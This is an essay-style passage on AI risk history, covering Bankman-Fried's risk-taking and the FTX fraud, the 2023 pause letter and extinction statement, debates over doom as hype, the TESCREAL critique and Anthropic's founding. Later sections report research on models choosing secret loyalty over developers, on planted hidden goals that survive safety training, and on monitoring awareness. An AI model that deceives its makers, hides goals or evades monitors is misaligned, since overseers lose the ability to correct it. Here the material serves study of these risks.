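The economist Tyler Cowen had pressed him on the theory a month before that interview, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, a utilitarian who judges acts only by the total happiness they produce. He also felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be neutral to risk when the welfare of a whole society is at stake. So Cowen proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything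 disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths would be out of each other's reach. If they weren't, people from one might have settled the other eventually, and the copy would add less than it seemed to. He then went along with the hypothetical and named no point at which he would stop. Cowen said that repeated play would lead to nonexistence by way of the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a coin game with infinite expected value that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered, "Well, not necessarily," and said it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

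One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 Earths, a gain of 2 per cent. Ten rounds have an expected value of 1.02¹⁰, about 1.22 Earths. A player who wins all ten has 1,024 Earths, but a single loss leaves nothing, and the chance of winning all ten is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12 per cent, or one in 840. After a hundred rounds the expected value has passed 7 Earths and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰. Every further round adds another 2 per cent to the expected value, so a player who maximises it never has a reason to stop, even though playing forever makes losing everything certain.

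Expected value is a good guide when gains and losses can offset each other. If a million people each bet a dollar at Cowen's odds, on separate tosses, the group will very probably end up between $18,000 and $22,000 ahead. Cowen's player bets everything on every toss, so after one loss the player has nothing left to bet and can't win the money back.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much of a fortune to risk in a long series of favourable bets. Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction *f* of his money at even odds, with a probability *p* of winning. A win multiplies his money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Because the results multiply, his long-run growth depends on the average logarithm, *p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). This is greatest when *f* equals 2*p* − 1. With a 51 per cent chance of winning, he should stake 2 per cent of his money.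 If he regularly stakes more than about 4 per cent, his fortune will shrink in the long run, even though every bet is in his favour. If he stakes everything, one loss ruins him. Under this rule Cowen's player could risk a fiftieth of the Earth, but the game requires him to risk all of it, so he should decline.

Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule and rejected it. In a Twitter thread of December 2020, he imagined having $100,000 and being offered a bet with a one in ten chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Kelly's formula gives a stake of about $10,000. He wrote that he would bet more like $50,000, because the value he placed on money was closer to linear than logarithmic. If he took the bet repeatedly and staked half his money each time, he would have a 35 per cent chance of losing the first ten bets, which would leave him with about $98. Someone following Kelly would still have around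 $35,000 after the same ten losses.

None of this shows that he was inconsistent. The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the Kelly rule because not everybody wants fast long-run growth, and a person who values money in proportion to its amount may prefer a tiny chance of a gigantic sum. Bankman-Fried could value Earths the same way. But if he keeps staking something irreplaceable to maximize expected value, he faces near-certain ruin, because the same bets that raise the average make it very likely that he will eventually lose everything.

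People who fear extinction have a particular reason to refuse the trade. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom suggested as a rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Anyone following that rule would refuse to play even one round of Cowen's game. To reach Bankman-Fried's answer, a person has to believe in a vast future and also think that a second civilisation is worth as much as the first.

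### FTX and Alameda

FTX gave Alameda privileges that no other customer had. Its software let Alameda's account fall far below zero without forcing a sale of its holdings, and many customers who thought they were paying dollars to FTX were paying into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. In the spring of 2022 cryptocurrency prices crashed and Alameda's lenders asked for their money back. Three of Bankman-Fried's closest deputies later pleaded guilty and testified that he had told them to use customers' deposits to cover the shortfall, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. One of them, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she drew up seven versions of its balance sheet for him and that a lender received the one that best hid that Alameda had borrowed from FTX.

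In early November a news site published figures showing that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had issued. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that he would sell his holding of the token, and FTX's customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars within days. FTX didn't have the money and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Customers had lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion.

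Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had made mistakes but never stolen. The jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* quotes Kaplan as saying at the hearing that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

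### The Future Fund and the Anthropic stake

Some of the fortune went to the causes he had said he was earning for. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, especially the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Bankman-Fried talked of giving $100 million that year to those two subjects, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sam Bankman-Fried*. By the end of June the fund had made more than 260 grants and investments worth about $130 million. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its staff's views on AI. It estimated that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, had a 15 per cent chance of getting out of control and wiping out humanity or ruining its prospects. The whole staff, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became a forecaster and investor, resigned when FTX collapsed. Many researchers never received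 their promised grants, and the bankruptcy estate asked others to pay money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, returned about $27 million.

Alameda put a much larger sum, $500 million, into the AI company Anthropic in the spring of 2022, when Anthropic was about a year old. The whole funding round came to $580 million. The estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion; Courthouse News reports a range of $1 billion to $1.4 billion. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the proceeds helped substantially to repay FTX's customers. Anthropic's founders have since distanced themselves somewhat from effective altruism.

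This investment probably matters more to the question of who hastened AI than everything the Future Fund did. It came seven months before ChatGPT, when few people would invest that much in a laboratory with no product, and it paid for the computing that a young company needs to catch up. Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023, so without it the company might well have found the money a year later. An estimate of the overall effect would also have to include the Future Fund's grants, which brought people into safety research, and the damage to that research when the grants stopped. It would be hard to tell whether the net effect was positive or negative, let alone how large it was.

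### Appeals and the request for a pardon

Bankman-Fried has spent 2026 trying to overturn his conviction. In April Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had written himself, and refused to let him withdraw it, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June the federal appeals court in Manhattan unanimously upheld both the verdict and the sentence.

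On appeal, Bankman-Fried mainly argued that FTX had always owned enough to pay everyone and had only run short of cash, and that Kaplan had stopped him from proving it. The Anthropic stake was one of his examples. The judges answered that the profit on the stake was irrelevant. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court had held that someone who lies to get another person's money commits fraud even if he doesn't mean to leave that person poorer. The appeals court wrote that customers became victims as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their deposits to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to return them.

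The repayment of FTX's customers does not vindicate Bankman-Fried's approach to risk, because they had not agreed to a venture investment in AI. They carried the risk of total loss, but when the bet paid off they got only the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, with interest. Customers who had held bitcoin therefore missed most of its later rise.

In September he petitioned the Supreme Court. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reports his complaint that prosecutors could suggest huge customer losses while he could not show that customers would get their money back. He also argues that the forfeiture is an excessive fine. The court should decide by the end of the year whether to hear the case.

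His chances of clemency look poor. He applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling, although Donald Trump had told the *New York Times* in January that he didn't plan to grant one (Mediaite, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Fraud Appeal Denied*). White points out that Bankman-Fried oddly chose the form for a pardon after the sentence is complete, which would restore rights such as voting but would not release him. In July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against clemency (Keely, 2026, *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency*). His projected release date is in 2044.

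### Did the philosophy cause the fraud?

Soon after FTX collapsed, Émile Torres argued that effective altruism was to blame for Bankman-Fried's conduct, or at least that longtermism had made it easier to justify. Torres asked what action could be too extreme if it secured a future with trillions of happy lives. Leif Wenar also blamed the movement in a 2024 *Wired* article. He described a culture that gave clever young people formulas in place of knowledge and let them feel like heroes, and he saw Bankman-Fried as one of its products.

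MacAskill replied on the day of the bankruptcy that anyone who had committed such a fraud had entirely abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He could cite his own book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), published three months before the collapse, which warned that naive calculations that justify doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord had told readers who worry about extinction never to act without integrity. Greaves and MacAskill had likewise excluded acts that break serious moral constraints from their argument for longtermism.

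MacAskill is right about what the movement's books teach, but Bankman-Fried did not claim to get his ethics from them. He called himself a Benthamite, and a pure Benthamite would accept theft whenever it did more good. Ellison testified that he had told her attempts to fit rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" into utilitarianism had failed, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She also remembered him saying that he would toss a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good.

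Ellison was a cooperating witness hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had reason to blame somebody else's ideas. But her account of the coin toss closely matches what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public almost two years earlier, when neither man had anything to gain by it, so her memory of his general views is probably accurate. Kaplan returned to the coin toss at the sentencing and treated Bankman-Fried's willingness to make it as a theme of the whole case.

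Bankman-Fried's later statements support different explanations of what he did. A few days after the bankruptcy, a Vox journalist asked him in an exchange of messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, though not all of it, and later explained that he had meant the things companies do to look good. At his trial and ever since, he has maintained that FTX was solvent and that he stole nothing. If he knowingly sacrificed his customers for the good of humanity, he is lying about that, and he might well be, since the alternative was to confess.

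The money moved in the middle of 2022, when Alameda's lenders wanted billions back and the honest course was to let Alameda fail. Traders with no interest in the far future have done what Bankman-Fried did in that position. Nick Leeson, for example, hid his losses at Barings Bank and kept raising his bets until the bank collapsed in 1995. The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" for property, political donations and investments, and the property he bought in the Bahamas did little to help future generations. MacAskill has come to favour a more ordinary explanation, that hubris and bad instincts played a larger part than any calculation. Research by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor, supports this view. He interviewed dozens of convicted executives and found that few had weighed the pros and cons before they broke the law.

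The philosophy's part in the bets is well documented, because Bankman-Fried described it before they went wrong. It was why he founded FTX when he expected it to fail, and why he was willing to stake far more than the Kelly rule allows. Its part in the theft has to be inferred, since nobody has produced a message from 2022 in which he justified taking deposits by what the money would do for humanity. Most likely, fear of losing the company gave him the motive, and his contempt for moral rules let him do what some other people would have refused to do. His appetite for risk had also led him to that choice.

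The events at Alameda in 2018 are difficult to square with Torres's claim that longtermism itself leads to such acts. About half the staff quit that spring because they thought Bankman-Fried was careless with money and untrustworthy. Many of them were effective altruists who had joined for the same reasons he had. *Time* reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill. A law firm's investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. But the leaders did know that former colleagues considered Bankman-Fried dishonest, and in 2022 MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

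## The extinction statement of 2023 and what public warnings do

OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Work on AI safety had just lost one of its richest patrons, but the chatbot brought the subject a much larger audience. By the following spring, newspapers were reporting fears of an AI catastrophe that had mostly been confined to blogs and philosophy papers. Two short texts helped bring about this coverage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group co-founded by Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, published a call for a pause in AI development. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a single sentence about extinction, which the heads of the three leading laboratories signed.

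### The letter and the sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter urged governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

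The letter says little about extinction, and it mentions propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs before the loss of control of civilisation. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign, Fortune (2023) reported. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not. The letter has since gathered almost 32,000 signatures.

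All three of them signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the fear easier to voice and to show experts who held it how many others did too. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. They included Mostaque; Mustafa Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and now ran the start-up Inflection AI; and two researchers who helped Musk start xAI that summer. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that no Meta executives had signed, and CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face on the list.

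### What the signers did next

The heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the pause letter, which called for an interruption to their work. The counterfactual argument excuses this less easily than it excuses founding a laboratory. The proposed pause was meant to cover everybody and be checked by outsiders, so nobody who signed was promising to stop while rivals carried on. Altman gave a different reason in April 2023, saying that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He had a point, since GPT-4 was a rather arbitrary line and nobody had an agreed way to verify a halt, but he didn't propose a better pause.

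The companies kept competing after May. Inflection raised $1.3 billion within about a month. Amazon agreed in September to invest in Anthropic, and Google released its Gemini models in December. In July OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligent machines. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both men had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

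The signers also took some precautions. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Inflection promised the White House in July that outside experts would test their systems before release. Meta and Amazon made the same promise without having signed the extinction statement, so the statement can't have had much to do with it.

Governments probably responded more than the companies did. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament that September. In November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up a public institute to test advanced models. Some of this would have happened anyway after ChatGPT, but von der Leyen's speech shows that the warning reached at least one leader. The British institute now examines models that the companies would otherwise have judged mostly themselves.

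### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but presents them as bad news. Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists, but the idea fits company heads at least as well. A customer who hears that a program might kill everybody may conclude that it is capable enough for ordinary business tasks. Vice, introducing a podcast with Vinsel, said "that's what people tell you when they're selling something" about such prophecies.

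The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint about the pause letter. The letter cites as evidence *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. Bender, Gebru and the others named in the citation objected within days. They thought the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies already harming people with them. Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attacked "end-of-humanity hype" in *Scientific American*.

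Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In a 2024 essay in *Noema*, Vallor argued that anyone who calls such a machine superhuman has already accepted that a human being is a set of tasks somebody will pay for. If she is right, people who warn of superhuman AI promote a low view of human beings along with the product, even if they own no shares in an AI company.

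It is harder to show that the warnings bring in money. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say there is no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the argument is sound on this point. By 2023 any investor could try ChatGPT for free, and Meta greatly increased its spending on AI while its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, mocked the idea of extinction.

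"No evidence" is too strong for earlier years, however, as DeepMind's introduction to Thiel shows. In 2010 an investor could learn something new from a warning by somebody who had thought hard about the subject, but by 2023 such a warning added very little. The advertising charge is therefore strongest against the obscure essayists, who had nothing to sell, and weaker against the chief executives, who had something to sell.

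As for motive, companies that sell dangerous products usually play down the danger, as Swoboda and colleagues point out about tobacco and energy firms. The comparison is limited because, unlike a cigarette's capacity to cause cancer, a computer program's capacity for mass destruction suggests that the product is powerful. What people in the industry said and did in private is better evidence of their motives, and Altman's 2015 emails to Musk suggest that his fear was sincere. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to American regulators that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that used danger purely as publicity would have had less reason to discourage such reports.

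### Does doom distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) recalls that four weeks after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who make this argument point to biased software, invasions of privacy, misinformation and job losses. They suspect that talk of extinction suits the companies. A writer in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and answered that a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from AI's creators than the harm they are already doing.

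Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument so that they can test each step. According to the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms through four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves, it lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The philosophers ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether such an effect would distract anyone from present harms.

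They find nearly all the causal links weak. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI, because they have money and access. When Google's Gemini model produced biased images in 2024, the company apologised and took the feature offline rather than trying to shift attention to superintelligence. Politicians also kept addressing present harms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

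The examples from politics are selective and slightly out of date. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and another on companion chatbots that includes protections for children, so attention to future risks had not displaced attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do little against a machine that escapes control, and a regulator with a small budget has to choose which problem to address.

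Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary people in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening paragraphs, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

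The participants then rated what AI might do on a five-point scale. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. If the distraction argument were right about the public, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

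One exception came in the May study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests some differences will look real by chance. After correction for this, the May result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In June they asked again with a larger sample and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The June participants were all American, so the experiments can't quite rule out an effect among the British.

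In every group of the June study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures, newspapers and research budgets, which were the critics' main worry. Participants read only five headlines. They could also rate every danger nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for one bill has to choose. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes made the suitably modest claim that long-term risks do not "automatically" displace present ones.

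The warnings may affect the public less than either side supposes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to picture, and have never experienced anything like extinction. Concern rises more when a message is about employment, relationships or mental health. Campaigners have an interest in finding that campaigns need better messages, but the finding is consistent with the Zurich ratings. It also gives people who fear extinction a practical reason to talk about nearer harms.

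### Baptists and bootleggers

The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the warnings are too effective at persuading governments. In an essay of June 2023 he borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that two groups favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, made the moral case for the laws, and bootleggers profited from having the Sunday trade to themselves. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to license a few large companies and shut out start-ups and free, openly published models.

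Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made the accusation more directly that October. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open models.

In many industries, a large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its rivals more. If a safety licence costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million pays half. Altman gave people reason to suspect this motive in May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. He added that the rules should not burden smaller companies and open projects, which counts against the suspicion, though this is easy to promise before anyone has drafted a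 law.

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed, provided a better test. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and face liability if they neglected precautions and a catastrophe followed. Very few start-ups could have spent enough to fall under it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Andreessen's firm and Ng opposed it, as did most of the supposed bootleggers.

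A defender of Andreessen could answer that incumbents want rules they have helped to write, preferably federal ones, and will fight any others. OpenAI did say that it preferred federal rules. But if support for regulation and opposition to it both count as attempted capture, no behaviour by a company could count against the theory. The theory also does not easily account for people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, as he pointed out in reply to Ng. The risk of regulatory capture is still a good reason to read any proposed law closely and ask who would be exempt. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, repeated the charge in 2025, against Anthropic in particular.

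The *Nature* editorial said that talk of doomsday weakens calls for regulation, while Andreessen says that it leads to too much regulation. They can't both be right about its main effect. The American record since 2023, with a vetoed bill and some modest disclosure requirements, suggests that both overestimated how much a frightening statement can influence a legislature.

### The TESCREAL argument

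Gebru and Torres make a deeper objection in an April 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They begin by asking why some of the richest companies in the world have made AGI their goal. A company normally builds a machine for a purpose and tests whether it serves that purpose safely. AGI, they argue, has no particular purpose because it is supposed to do everything, so nobody can list the tests it would have to pass.

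Gebru and Torres answer that the people who founded and paid for the AGI laboratories came out of a group of related movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and modern cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. The other movements are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that all of these movements share members, donors and a vision of the future in which superior beings fill the galaxy.

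Gebru and Torres then trace the movements back to eugenics, the attempt in Britain and America to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading British eugenicist. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less gifted people would have more children, though he did not think it an urgent danger. Gebru and Torres conclude from this history, and from remarks by living members of the movements, that racism, contempt for disabled people and belief in a ranking of human intelligence remain widespread among those who want AGI.

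The last step in the argument is that people with these attitudes build systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid being held responsible. Gebru and Torres therefore advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols. On this view, doomers and accelerationists are closely related. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, quotes Torres as saying that the two camps imagine futures that are "more or less identical".

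Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people, but both assume that AI will decide the future and that descendants of humanity should spread among the stars. People in Silicon Valley often don't notice these shared assumptions, but an outsider can, much as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres infers a single ideology from the shared assumptions. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism, and many donate money for malaria nets. Brennan is defending friends, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but anyone can check the examples.

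Brennan also argues that the quarrel is mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI may kill everybody within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, even without a theory about trillions of future people. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want nearly the same thing from the laboratories, although Torres calls Yudkowsky's beliefs profoundly dangerous.

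The TESCREAL argument is strongest where it links these movements to the laboratories, since people from the movements helped pay for DeepMind and OpenAI. But the wish for a general machine is older than most of the movements on the list. The researchers who named the field of artificial intelligence in 1955 already hoped to simulate every feature of human intelligence. The argument's weakest step is the one from eugenics. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics in the service of eugenics, but using their methods does not make a medical trial racist. To show that old attitudes shape present systems, Gebru and Torres would have to show that laboratories with these beliefs build more harmful products than laboratories without them, and biased software was common at companies where longtermism was unknown.

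### Can warnings teach machines to misbehave?

Language models learn by predicting large amounts of text, some of which describes AI systems. If most of those descriptions show machines deceiving their makers, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might deceive too, because that is how such characters behave. The AI researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. If it happens, writing about the dangers of AI could make AI more dangerous.

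*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had filtered out most writing about AI, along with stories of malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs choosing to betray people for one model, and AIs choosing to behave well in the same situations for the other.

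The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. Many came from well-known writing about AI risk. In one, based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which an AI designs its own successor, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The researchers took another set from textbooks and wrote no training documents to match it, to see whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, those that serve the AI against its makers' wishes.

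| What the model read | Scenarios matched by the invented documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad AI raised misaligned choices by six percentage points, to 51 per cent, on the matched scenarios and had no effect on the others. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so this result shows little if any preference for misaligned choices. The examples of good AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios.

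Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of betrayal now behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. But the harm survived post-training in some versions where they added the bad stories only near the end of the earlier training.

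These models are far smaller and weaker than commercial models. They answered multiple-choice questions and never had to act. Training cost too much for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. The post-training was simpler than a frontier laboratory's and aimed mostly at preventing misuse by people, so it did not fairly test what a laboratory could do against deceit.

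The most worrying number for people who write warnings is the fall from 45 to 31 per cent when the researchers removed AI material. But the filter took out news, product talk and science fiction as well as essays on extinction, and nobody knows how much each contributed to the effect. Hollywood films may have done more harm than Yudkowsky's essays. Tice and colleagues had to add more than seven million documents, about 2,780 for every matched scenario, to worsen the score by six points, so one more essay will make no measurable difference.

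Laboratories choose what their models read, so they can do much more about the problem than writers can. Good examples added in the last 1 per cent of training worked almost as well as examples spread throughout, and they lowered the models' average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points. Many of the useful documents showed an AI that considers betrayal and decides against it, so a writer who wants to help could include both the danger and that ending. The researchers are more wary of technical writing that explains how overseers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use it to work out when somebody is watching. They think laboratories may need to keep some of that writing out of the training data.

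## Anthropic's case for building what it fears

Dario Amodei led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He left at the end of 2020 and launched Anthropic in 2021 with six former colleagues, including his sister Daniela, now its president, and Jared Kaplan, who had been a professor of theoretical physics. The founders said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, Vox reported in a 2023 profile. Anthropic needed the same chips and the same kind of researchers as OpenAI, and soon the same kind of investors.

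The founders tried to limit what investors could make them do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal cover if shareholders sue them for not maximising profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that it cannot sell and that pay no dividend. Under the 2023 plan, these shares would eventually let the trust elect three of Anthropic's five directors. The trustees own no stake in the company, so they would lose no money by telling it to stop.

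### Why build it at all

The founders gave their reasons in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They expected AI to keep advancing whatever they did. In 2019 several of them had worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developers give it more data and computing power. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, yet training one still cost far less than building a space telescope, so developers had plenty of room to use more. The founders would have liked the transition to advanced AI to take centuries but did not expect it to. Amodei still thinks AI will keep advancing regardless. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay from that January in which he called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable".

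If powerful AI is coming, somebody has to learn to control it, and the founders thought they could not learn enough from small models. Skilful deception, for example, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AIs debate each other while a person judges, work only with capable models. And if large models turn out to be uncontrollable, only experiments on large models will convince anyone of it.

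A Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, plan one such experiment. He wanted to train a version of Claude, the company's model, to pursue a secret goal (using the word "paperclip" as often as possible) and then see whether ordinary training would remove the deceit. In January 2024 he and his colleagues published related experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove bad behaviour they had planted. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. This supports the case for studying large models, but a laboratory could run such experiments without selling its models or trying to lead the industry.

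Amodei wants to lead because of what he calls a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. There is also some public evidence of copying. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. The British government had also been asking companies for such policies, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit.

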